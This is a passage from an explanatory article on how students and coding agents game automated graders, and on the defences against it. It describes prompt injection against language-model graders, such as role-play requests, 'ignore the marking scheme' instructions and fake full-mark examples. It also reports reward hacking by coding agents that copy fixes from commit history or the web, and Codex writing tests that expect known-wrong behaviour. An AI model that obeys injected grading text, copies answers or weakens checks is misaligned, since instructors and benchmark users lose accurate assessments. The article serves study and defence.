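If the inputs are new each time, the grader can't store the expected results in advance. It has to calculate them with a reference solution, which makes redirection possible.

VPL compiled the student's code together with the grader's. If a student misspelled the name of the required method, the compiler's error message included the line of the grader that compared the student's method with the reference solution. Students could therefore learn by accident that a reference solution existed and what it was called. In a redirected submission, the student's method calls the reference solution and returns its result, so the grader compares the reference solution with itself.

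Kratzke rejected the simplest remedy, hiding error messages, because beginners need them to find their mistakes. Removing only the revealing parts is difficult, since the wording can change with every compiler version. He instead scanned submissions for calls to the reference solution and gave zero points if he found any. He also banned reflection, a Java feature that lets a program look up and call other code indirectly, because students could use it to evade the scan.

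Autograders still use reference solutions. Zmuda (2026), for example, presents a Java framework that runs a student's method and an instructor's on the same test cases and compares the results. This design is a weakness only if the submitted code can access the instructor's code.

Injection targets the component that records the grade. It was possible in Lübeck because the submission and the grader sent their output through the same channel, and the component couldn't distinguish their messages. VPL ran submissions in a sandbox, a closed environment that protects the host computer from harmful code, but the grader's tests ran in the same sandbox, so it didn't protect the grade.

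Running the submission and the grader as separate processes would prevent most redirection and injection. The grader would send inputs to the student's program, receive only its answers, and compare them with the reference solution somewhere the student's code can't reach. In 2019, Kratzke knew of no unit testing framework that did this. As a stopgap, he made sure the grader's own result always replaced anything a submission had written, and he prevented submissions from ending the run early.

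### Why a comment can pass for a loop

Evasion concerns assignments that require a particular technique. In one of Kratzke's examples, students have to count characters recursively, using a method that checks one character and then calls itself on the rest of the text. In the evasive solution, the method instead calls a second method with the same name and an extra parameter, and the second method counts with a loop. Java treats these as two different methods, so the solution is not recursive.

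The program returns the right number for every input, so neither held-out nor randomised tests can detect the problem. This pattern is also the most likely to be an honest mistake, because a beginner could easily believe it is recursion.

To enforce a technique, a grader has to look at the code. The crudest way is to search the text for a keyword. If an assignment requires a loop and the grader searches for "for", a program without a loop can pass by including the comment "works for any text". A variable called "format" might be enough. Searching for forbidden words can penalize programs that follow the rules. If "while" is forbidden, a student could lose points for writing "this may take a while" in a comment.

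A syntax-tree check parses the program and searches its syntax tree instead of its text. A loop appears in the tree as a loop statement, so a comment that mentions a loop isn't counted as one. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) parsed changed files in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, a study of how well coding agents test their own changes, and discarded every pull request that had altered only comments or documentation strings.

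Kratzke was developing a short notation for such checks. With it, an instructor can select every loop outside the main method and mark it with the remark "no loop". This catches the fake recursion, because the loop in the second method is part of the tree.

But a loop can also be part of the tree and do nothing. Take three invented submissions for an assignment that requires a loop:

| Submission | Keyword search | Syntax-tree check | Results change if the loop is deleted |
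|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, but a comment containing "for" | Passes | Fails | No loop to delete |
| A loop in a method that nothing calls | Passes | Passes | No |
| A loop that counts the characters | Passes | Passes | Yes |

The loop in the second submission is dead code, meaning it never runs. A grader can expose it by deleting the loop and rerunning the tests. If every result stays the same, the loop had no effect that the tests can detect.

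Syntax-tree checks work better for bans than for requirements. If the tree has no loop, the student didn't write one, but a loop in the tree may play no part in solving the task. Banning loops isn't enough to require recursion, because Java's library includes functions that can count matching characters without a visible loop. A course that wants recursion has to ban those functions as well.

Kratzke built his countermeasures into *JEdUnit*, Lübeck University of Applied Sciences' open-source testing framework for small Java assignments in VPL. It adds randomised tests and code inspection to ordinary unit testing, and separates the grader from the submission. He validated it in another programming course and reported that it detected the four patterns and reduced cheating to zero. The result is encouraging, but Kratzke was evaluating his own tool, and JEdUnit looks for tricks he already knew,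 so the result doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating.

### Learning the grader by resubmitting

Even held-out tests leak information if students can submit as often as they like. Each new grade shows whether the last change helped, so a student can raise the score by trial and error without understanding the task. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021) describe such students as "learning the grader, not learning the concepts" in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*.

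Baniassad and colleagues teach a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. In autumn 2019, 163 pairs of students worked on a project graded by 42 tests. Students had to wait 12 hours between grade requests, and their best result counted. In earlier terms the last result had counted, and students had restored their best version before the deadline. Despite the 12-hour wait, 46% of the pairs submitted a version that scored lower than the one before. The instructors took this as a sign that students were using the autograder in place of their own tests.

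The following term, the instructors imposed a permanent penalty of half the size of every drop in a pair's score, except the worst one. A pair penalized for falling from 89 to 87 lost one point, so its final grade could be at most 99. The instructors also removed the waiting time, gave students a few basic tests to run before submitting, and told them to think of each submission as a release to a client.

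| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Pairs with at least one drop | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

Submissions may have fallen less than the counts suggest. In 2019, the system couldn't distinguish a request for a grade from an ordinary push, so the study counted both as submissions. The penalty gave students a reason to keep unfinished work on a separate branch, and some of the missing submissions may be pushes they made there instead.

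The mean grade fell by ten points while the median hardly moved, so a minority of pairs must have done much worse. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the earlier grades were inflated and the new ones more accurate, though they call this conjecture. It can't be the whole explanation, because one pair reported failing after waiting so long to submit that they missed the deadline, and 12 others said they stopped at 90–95% to avoid risking a penalty. None of those 12 had used up their free drop.

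In a survey, about a third of the students said they had tested their own code more, and about a fifth mentioned stress. Nobody knows whether their tests were good, because the course had stopped grading test coverage and many students didn't hand their tests in.

The penalty also does little against overfitting. If a student adds one memorised answer at a time, the score rises steadily without a drop, which looks like careful work. The penalty discourages careless guessing, but a course that uses it still needs randomised tests.

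### Grading the students' own tests

Other courses require students to hand in tests and grade those too, usually by coverage. A short program from the invented library shows the problem. Loans are free for 14 days, and each further day costs 50 cents:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 14:
        return (days - 14) * 50
    return 0
```

Suppose a student's test calls this function once with 10 days and once with 20, but doesn't check the results. The first call runs the last line and the second runs the line above it, so the test reaches 100% coverage. It would still pass if the function calculated the wrong fee.

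Mutation testing would expose such a test. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" that copy, or mutant. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number planted. Four mutants of the library function give these results:

| Planted fault | Test that checks nothing | Test that expects 0 for 10 days and 300 for 20 days |
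|---|---|---|
| ">" becomes "<" | Missed | Caught |
| "−" becomes "+" | Missed | Caught |
| 50 becomes 51 | Missed | Caught |
| The first 14 becomes 15 | Missed | Missed |
| **Mutation score** | **0%** | **75%** |
| **Coverage** | **100%** | **100%** |

The last fault makes the 15th day free. To catch it, the student needs another test that expects a fee of 50 cents after 15 days. Mutation testing therefore reveals a specific missing test, even though coverage was already at its maximum.

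If the student added a check to the first test that the fee is a number, the test would still miss all four faults, because the faulty versions return numbers too.

Some mutants are impossible to kill because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, if ">" becomes "≥", the program still calculates a fee of (14 − 14) × 50 = 0 for a loan of 14 days. A score below 100% therefore doesn't always mean that the tests are incomplete.

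*Mind the Gap* (2023) calls the difference between coverage and mutation score the "oracle gap", after the testers' term for whatever decides if a result is correct. The first test has a gap of 100 percentage points and the second a gap of 25. A large gap indicates code that tests run but hardly check. A small gap indicates good checking only if coverage is high, because tests that run none of the program, like the 13,000 generated ones in the Brazilian course, score zero on both measures and so have no gap.

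Real students' tests can also reach high coverage but miss many bugs. In a data structures course that Edwards examined, where coverage determined the grade, the students' tests averaged 95.4% coverage but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. *Sojourner under Sabotage* (2025) studied players of a game in which they had to reach 50% coverage to protect a program from a planted bug. They always exceeded 50%. Their tests detected the bug most often on the first level, but even there the detection rate was only about 75% in the more experienced group and 63% in the other. Higher coverage was weakly correlated with finding more bugs.

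### Whether mutation scores predict real bugs

Planted faults are simpler than most mistakes people make, so tests with a high mutation score might still miss real bugs. Two studies of student tests come to different conclusions about this.

*Comparing test quality measures for assessing student-written tests* (2014) compared how well three measures predict the number of bugs a set of tests would reveal in students' programs. The measures were coverage, mutation score and "all-pairs", which runs every student's tests on every other student's program. All-pairs was the best predictor, and neither coverage nor mutation score correlated strongly with the number of bugs revealed.

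Perretta, DeOrio and colleagues had better results with mutation testing in *On the Use of Mutation Analysis for Evaluating Student Test Suite Quality* (2022), which analysed 2,711 submissions for five assignments at three American universities. On four of the assignments, mutation scores correlated strongly with the share of instructors' planted faults that the students' tests detected. The researchers attribute the weak correlation on the fifth mainly to poorly chosen faults. On the two assignments for which they also had the students' programs, mutation scores had a moderately strong correlation with how well the tests detected faulty programs.

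The studies may disagree less than they seem to. The 2022 study's strong correlations are with faults that instructors planted by hand, which resemble mutants. The correlation was weaker when Perretta and colleagues used students' own mistakes, as the 2014 study did. All-pairs also had an advantage in 2014, because both it and the outcome it was supposed to predict came from running tests on students' programs.

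The number of runs all-pairs needs grows with the square of the class size, so 300 students with one program each would need about 90,000. It also requires fairly complete programs, as *Fast and Accurate Incremental Feedback for Students' Software Tests* points out, so it can't give feedback early in an assignment. Mutation testing can also take a lot of computation. Hall and Baniassad (2022), in *Evaluating the Quality of Student-Written Software Tests with Curated Mutation Analysis*, reduced it by grading with a small set of handwritten mutants. Students graded this way wrote more correct tests and checked more of what the code did than students graded by coverage.

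Students could also game a mutation score, because a single test that always fails would "kill" every mutant. Perretta and colleagues explain that instructors typically run the tests on a correct program first and discard any that fail. In their data, instructors discarded only the faulty test for some assignments but all of the student's tests for others, so a student could lose every test over one honest misunderstanding.

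### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents now write many tests, including tests for their own code. Checking whether each test contains an assertion is stricter than counting tests, and agents do well on that check. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests with signs of agent involvement and 95,759 without, all from the same 391 Java projects. Tests added in pull requests with signs of agent involvement were more likely to check a result, with an odds ratio of 1.71. If half of the tests added in the other pull requests checked a result, about 63% of the tests in the agent group would.

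That figure would include even an assertion that a fee is a number, so it doesn't show that the tests are better. Milanese and colleagues found no difference in test coverage between the two groups' changes, and they consider the effect on test quality uncertain. Their comparison group probably includes unlabelled agent work, which would make the two groups look more alike.

Dipongkor and colleagues studied only agents' pull requests and measured what the new tests added. Agents included test changes in 49.6% of the 4,387 pull requests that changed non-test code. Among those the researchers could run, the test changes increased coverage of the agent's new code in 35.9% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones. In Java, existing tests often already covered the new code completely. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without an increase contained new tests that did not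 cover the lines the agent had changed. A project that only requires tests with every change would have accepted these pull requests.

Agents do better when writing tests is the whole assignment. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues at the company Code Metal removed the tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. They then planted up to 120 faults in each project. They also replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful. A test that still passes with the stubs is vacuous, because it would pass on a program that doesn't work at all.

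| Who wrote the tests | Coverage | Mutation score | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| The projects' developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

All three agents' tests had higher coverage and mutation scores than the developers' tests. The gap between the two measures is 11 to 15 percentage points for the agents and 14 for the developers, so the agents' tests check the code they run about as well as the developers' do. Much of the agents' lead comes from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as the developers. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and on the largest ones, with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as the developers.

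Pasternak and colleagues also examined Codex's reasoning in 675 runs. In 11.1% of them, the final tests contained a bad standard of correctness. Sometimes Codex recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but wrote a test that expected it anyway, or weakened an assertion until it no longer tested the intended property. This is a separate problem from agents exploiting tests to get a better score, but a weakened test can hide a fault whatever the reason for it.

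A mutation score can't expose a test that expects the wrong behaviour. Suppose the library program charges 60 cents a day by mistake, and an agent runs it, sees a fee of 360 cents for 20 days and writes a test that expects 360. The test passes and kills the same mutants as a correct test would. An instructor who ran the test on a correct program would notice the error, because the test would fail. Most software projects have no correct version to compare with, so someone who knows what the fee should be has to read the test.

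## Language-model graders that respond to comments, names and instructions

A language model can read a program much faster than a teaching assistant and can assess qualities that tests don't measure, such as clarity. An LLM judge usually bases its verdict on one long prompt containing the grading instructions, the task description and the submission, without running the code.

Comments and the choice of variable names don't affect what a compiled program does, but an LLM judge reads them along with the rest of the code. Suppose the library program's fee function charges 60 cents a day instead of 50, and a comment above it says "charges 50 cents a day, as specified". The comment gives the judge evidence that the function is correct when it isn't. Comments and names are surface markers that usually describe code accurately, so a judge that relies on them will usually be right.

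The other weakness is that the grader receives the student's text and the instructor's text in the same prompt. Because language models are trained to follow instructions, the grader may follow one that a student puts in a comment. Placing instructions in material that a model is only supposed to process is called prompt injection.

### How good the judges are when nobody misleads them

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-competition problems. Each pair contained one right answer and one wrong one, and the judge had to pick the right one without running anything. The answers were programs, repairs to faulty programs or unit tests, all written by language models. The researchers had already identified the right answer in each pair using tests or reference answers.

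The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that don't reason at length before answering stayed below 60%. These models were all more than a year old by October 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

Reversing the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Scoring one program at a time, as a course would, avoids that problem, but when ten of the models did this on a scale from 1 to 5, the right and wrong programs got the same score in roughly half of the pairs. In the version of the study presented at the ACL conference, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also changed variable names and added misleading comments, and they report that all models were sensitive to such changes.

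Correctness is only part of what people want from code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language-model judges with developers who had chosen between two AI-written answers during their own work. The choices came from code completion, chat, and edits to existing code. Mittal and colleagues showed each pair to the judges in both orders and set aside the pairs where the verdict changed with the order. On the remaining pairs, the best judge in each setting agreed with the developer 56% to 68% of the time. (The paper's tool, TRACE, is unrelated to Yu and Zagula's grader of the same name.)

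Some of that disagreement is a matter of taste. When human annotators judged 30 of the pairs in each setting, their majority choice matched the developer's in only 67% to 83% of cases.

To find out what influenced the judges, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare the answers in each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then estimated how much weight developers and judges gave each criterion. For code completion, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear, which might not matter in a course that grades correctness. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations than the developers did, which is a more serious problem for grading because students can easily write more.

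### Six changes that leave the program working as before

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how comments and names affect models' judgments of code. They took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human-written program per problem. After deleting the original comments, they asked six models whether each program was correct. They then asked again with one change at a time, none of which affected how the program ran.

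These are the results for GPT-4o on the Python programs:

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment declares the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| A comment implies that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variables get random 24-letter names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| The program gains a function that nothing calls | 77.7% | 32.8% |
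| A comment implies that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describe the code's purpose wrongly | 60.5% | 17.5% |

When a short comment declared the code correct, judges accepted one more wrong program for about every eight they graded. This was the most effective way to make judges lenient across all six models. It worked best on the two open Llama models, whose accuracy on correct and incorrect programs shifted by an average of 25 and 29 percentage points.

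Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Without the comment, the larger Llama model accepted only 49.0% of the correct Python programs and rejected 83.5% of the incorrect ones, an average accuracy of about 66%. With the comment, it accepted 83.3% of the correct programs and rejected 58.1% of the incorrect ones, an average of about 71%. The model had been rejecting too many correct programs, so the comment's false claim raised its average accuracy even though it would also help students who failed the task. An instructor would need to check the two error rates separately to notice the problem.

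Other changes hurt students who had done nothing wrong. Comments that misdescribed the code lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Students can leave such comments by accident, since many forget to update a comment after changing the code. A comment saying that the programmer was a beginner lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct JavaScript programs from 67.2% to 48.4%.

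The results for random names are odd, because people generally find such names harder to read. Moon and colleagues tested random names of different lengths with Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-letter names made it stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency increased with length.

Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. With eight unused functions in each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect programs, up from 37% without them. The additions also lengthened the programs from about 350 characters to almost 2,000, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length. DeliveryFast's 28,000 unused functions were meant to inflate a line count, but far less padding of the same kind can also mislead a judge that reads the code.

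The instructor's own prompt can also distort the verdict. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard kept the code the same and varied the text around it, for example by adding a distraction or a cue about authority. A distraction reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. A judge based on a general-purpose Qwen model answered in the required format for only about 44% of inputs. Results from one prompt may not carry over to another, even with the same model, so staff should test the exact prompt they intend to use.

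### Instructions addressed to the grader

The comments in Moon and colleagues' study made claims about the code. A student can also use a comment to tell the judge what grade to give.

In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) collected about 25,000 incorrect student programs from four academic sources. They added text to each program using techniques adapted from research on bypassing language models' safety rules, then had six models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models) grade the results out of 100. An attack counted as successful if the score exceeded the deserved one by more than 15%.

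Role play, which adds a request for the judge to act as a lenient teacher, was by far the most effective technique. It succeeded 88% of the time on average, ranging from 58% with Gemma 3 to 98% with GPT-4.1 Mini, and raised scores by an average of 51 points. Disguising the request as part of a research study succeeded 97% of the time with GPT-4.1 Mini and 81% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but at most 39% with any open model.

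The other 15 techniques in the published results succeeded between 12% and 37% of the time, but programs using them scored on average about one point below what they deserved. The success rate compares the judge's score with the deserved score, not with the same judge's score for the unaltered program, so a judge that is sometimes too generous would produce "successes" even if the added text did nothing. The evidence for role play is convincing because the score increases are so large, but the lower success rates of the other techniques may mostly reflect ordinary grading errors. The study also gives conflicting mean success rates for Llama 3.1, 65.8% in the text and 40.4% in the table.

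In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison, between each judge's scores for the same answer with and without the added text. They studied 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, but no code. They limited the attacker to what a student in an exam could do, which meant using the same text for every question without knowing the grading instructions.

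They tried three kinds of attack:

- handwritten instructions, for instance to ignore the marking scheme or adopt a different role
- instructions that another language model had improved over several rounds, using only the resulting scores as feedback
- 32 invented examples of student answers, each with full marks and a favourable explanation, placed before the real answer

On average, 56.9% of the attacks raised the score, counting even the smallest increase. The invented examples worked best overall. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, both kinds of instruction succeeded less than 10% of the time in every subject, but the invented examples raised its scores far more often. The handwritten instructions worked every time on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

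The increases can be large enough to change a student's final grade. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an injected instruction raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when the prompt had no protection.

### A company that found almost no effect

Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports a very different result. The company, which sells tools for measuring software teams, uses an LLM judge to compare coding agents on companies' past tasks. It tested the judge for bias by having it score patches (proposed code changes) that had failed their tests. Adding comments that claimed a patch was correct and complete raised the average score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding neutral comments lowered it by 0.009, and removing the original comments lowered it by 0.006. None of these differences was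 statistically significant.

More elaborate additions lowered scores. Faros AI added about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five professional-sounding comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, without changing the faulty logic. Their scores fell by an average of 0.05. Scores also fell for JavaScript and TypeScript (by 0.07) and for Go (by 0.03).

The judge still scored some styles higher than others. Among patches that passed no tests, those from a model that had solved only 16% of the tasks had the highest average score, 0.86. Faros AI also compared patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with different coding tools, and failed patches averaged 0.68 with one tool and 0.47 with another. Faros AI calls this the "effort halo". After ruling out comments, logging and error handling, it attributes the effect to the overall structure of the code, which it acknowledges is an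 inference.

Separating claims from instructions resolves part of the conflict with the other studies. Faros AI tested persuasive claims, but not invented grading examples or comments that ask the judge to play a role, so its results don't cast doubt on the role-play figures. Sahoo and colleagues also found that claims worked badly. Comments offering supposed evidence, such as that all tests had passed, had the lowest success rate of any technique (12%), and programs containing them scored 12 points below what they deserved.

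The disagreement with Moon and colleagues is harder to explain, because both studies added comments declaring faulty code correct. Four differences between the studies might help explain it.

Moon and colleagues asked the grader for a verdict on the whole program. In Faros AI's setup, one model reads the project and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct solution must do, and a second model scores the patch against it. A comment that says the code is correct doesn't satisfy any item on such a list. Most of the points deducted for the extra logging were on items about staying within the scope of the task, which shows that the checklist affected the scores.

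The contest programs were short, averaging about 350 characters in Python, and Moon and colleagues had removed all other comments. The added claim was therefore the only comment in a small file. A patch for a real project can contain many other cues.

Moon and colleagues used models that were old by 2026, and Faros AI doesn't name the models it used as judges. Newer models may be better at ignoring unsupported claims, but a bigger model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Wrong descriptions misled GPT-4o more easily than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

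Average scores for failed patches were already between 0.68 and 0.87 for the seven models in Faros AI's main comparison, which limited how much the comments could raise them. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing comments didn't lower the scores either.

The checklist is probably the most important difference between the two studies, but neither tested one judge on the same programs with both kinds of prompt. Faros AI also has a commercial interest in showing that its judge is hard to manipulate, although it published the style bias too, which goes against that interest. Until somebody outside the company repeats the experiment, a course should not assume that a checklist makes comments harmless. Nor should it expect any marking scheme to stop injected instructions, since the judges manipulated by role play were also given one.

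### Telling the judge to treat the submission as data

The simplest defence against injection is to mark where the submission begins and ends, and to tell the judge to treat everything in between as material to grade. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (2024) describes a course with more than 1,000 students that put each submission between two fixed sentences, but a student still found a way around them. The instructors then repeated, in stronger terms, that the judge should ignore any changes to the grading rules, and the new prompt resisted the methods students had used so far.

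Li and colleagues tested such warnings systematically and compared them with PIGuard, a separate model that looks for injected text before grading. Averaging their published results over the five judges gives these success rates for the attacks:

| Attack | With a warning in the prompt | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions | 46% | 8% |
| Instructions improved by a model | 22% | 8% |
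| Invented grading examples | 65% | 18% |

The effect of a warning depends heavily on the judge. With a warning in place, handwritten instructions still succeeded 95% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The warning's position may also matter. In a case study with one small model, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected text (how strongly its processing draws on that text) by 54.5%, while warnings placed after the answer reduced it by only about 28% and 32%. Warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%.

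PIGuard did much better, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. Li and colleagues assumed that every answer it caught would get the score earned without the injected text. In practice, somebody has to remove that text or grade the answer by hand. Guard models can also miss attacks that don't look like instructions. PIGuard missed about 22% of the answers with invented examples. Another guard, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the handwritten instructions but only 3% of the invented examples.

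False alarms are rare but matter when few students cheat. The published figures imply that PIGuard flags about 0.4% of honest answers. If 10 out of 1,000 students added handwritten instructions, it would catch about nine and also flag about four honest students. Staff can check these 13 cases in minutes, because an injected instruction is visible in the file. The false alarm rate may be higher for programs, where honest comments often contain commands, such as a reminder to ignore empty input.

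### Removing comments and normalising names

A grader can also delete all comments before the judge sees the code. This stops every attack that depends on comments, whether the comment makes a claim or gives an instruction, and it protects honest students whose comments are out of date.

Removing comments from code seems to reduce judges' accuracy only slightly. Across the 12 judges that Jiang and colleagues tested, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, a drop they describe as significant. The largest drop was about three points, and two judges did slightly better without comments. The comments were honest, so the experiment didn't measure how much removing deceptive ones would help.

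Even if a grader deletes comments, people can still hide text in printed messages, function names and the README. Deleting comments also requires a parser. A plain text search for "#", Python's comment symbol, would damage a program that prints that symbol and would miss documentation strings, which Python treats as ordinary text values.

If documentation counts towards the grade, staff can't delete the comments, but they could grade each submission twice, once without comments for correctness and once with comments for documentation only. The second judge would still be open to manipulation, and it would need to see the code as well because a comment can be well written but wrong. But if documentation is worth 10 marks out of 100, an injected instruction could gain the student at most 10 marks, whereas with a single judge and a single prompt it could affect all 100. The tool that Ferrão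 and colleagues tested at Insper had no such separation, and it credited a student with a feature because of a comment. A tool like that could take authorship from Git and use comments only to describe the code.

Normalising names means replacing each variable name with a neutral one, so that a student's choice of names can't influence the judge. In Moon and colleagues' tests, random names made most judges more lenient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48% of the incorrect Python programs after the change instead of 37%. If staff rename the variables in every submission, no student gains an advantage over another, but more faulty programs may pass. Renaming also removes information that a judge needs to assess readability. Moon and colleagues studied renaming as a source of bias, and none of these studies tested it as a defence, so a course should first try it on programs with known grades.

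### Running the code and respecting small differences

Where held-out tests exist, staff should use them to decide whether a program works, because comments can't change a test's result. Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict is a poor substitute. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash do this, a comment declaring the code correct still reduced its accuracy on incorrect programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 points without the test-writing step. Its average accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.75%.

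The judge can then grade what tests don't cover. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a rule-based program recompute the test results and limit how far the judge can raise a score. They also suggest that a different model and a test run decide appeals, and that a person step in if the results differ by more than ten points. They tested none of these proposals.

Even a judge that nobody has manipulated isn't precise enough to support every ranking. Faros AI calculated that its judge could reliably separate two coding agents only if their average scores differed by at least 0.07, which corresponded to about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. The company now treats smaller differences as ties unless a sample of tasks with real test results supports a ranking. A hackathon could similarly show the judge each pair of projects in both orders and declare a tie if the winner changes.

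The 0.07 figure applies to averages over many tasks, so it would not carry over to a course, where a single student's score is likely to be less certain. Faros AI also found that style matters less when choosing among several patches for the same task, since one model's style tends to affect its good and bad patches alike. That does not hold in a class, where every submission has a different author. Staff would have to measure their own judge's margin of error, for instance by comparing its scores with careful human grades for a sample of past submissions. They would then have to read for themselves any program whose score falls within that margin of the pass mark.

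## Coding agents that look for the answer instead of writing it

Benchmarks for coding agents mostly rely on held-out tests, and code comments can't change the results of those tests. But many of the tasks are bugs that someone has already fixed publicly, so an agent can pass by finding the fix and copying it. Researchers count this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score from an automated check without doing the intended task.

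### How an old snapshot can contain the later fix

SWE-bench, which set the pattern for these benchmarks, is built from real problem reports, or issues, in open-source projects, along with the changes that later solved them and the tests that came with those changes. The agent gets the issue and a snapshot of the project from just before the fix, and works in a container, which behaves like a small separate computer. It submits a patch, and the grader runs the held-out tests on the patched project. Some of these tests failed before the real fix and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails.

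The obvious way to make a snapshot is to copy the whole repository and move it back to the commit before the fix. This changes the files in the working folder but doesn't delete the later commits, which give away the answer in a benchmark. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains why they are hard to remove. Branches copied from the original project can still point to newer commits. Even if the builders delete those branches, the commits stay in Git's storage until a cleanup, which by default keeps recent ones. GitHub likewise kept serving the commits that UmbraTrail's team had replaced, which helped to expose a forgery.

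The fix is also on the public web, in newer releases of the software, and perhaps in the model's memory, since models train on public code. The container can also include hints that a fix exists. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The container's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the solution.

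### Leaks in two benchmarks

In 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's issue tracker that the repositories in its containers included commits from after the snapshot, which agents could exploit. SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later history and did more cleaning in early 2026, but anyone who had downloaded the older containers still had those commits. The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history.

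SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, had the same problem, which users reported in 2025 and again in 2026. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes such a leak at a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend of training, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the staff suspected an exploit and soon found one. Comparing scores across benchmarks is an easy way to spot a possible leak, but it would miss one that affects all of them.

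### What the scores were worth

Jain, who works at the coding tool company Cursor, wanted to know how much of a score came from copying. He had a language model review the action logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which runs had passed. An action log records each command an agent ran and its output, often with the agent's reasoning. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Agents had found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the commit history in 9%.

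Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a sealed setup. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked network access, except to package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard setup | Sealed setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
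| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Sealing the environment changed the ranking as well as the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of 18 model settings to last. Composer is Cursor's own model, so the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate its drop.

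The scores fell by much less than the share of copied answers. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose answers it looked up, its score would have dropped by about 55 points (63% of 87.1). It dropped by 14, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking. Dan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying the published solution word for word. It still solved 237 of them (68%) once GitHub was blocked.

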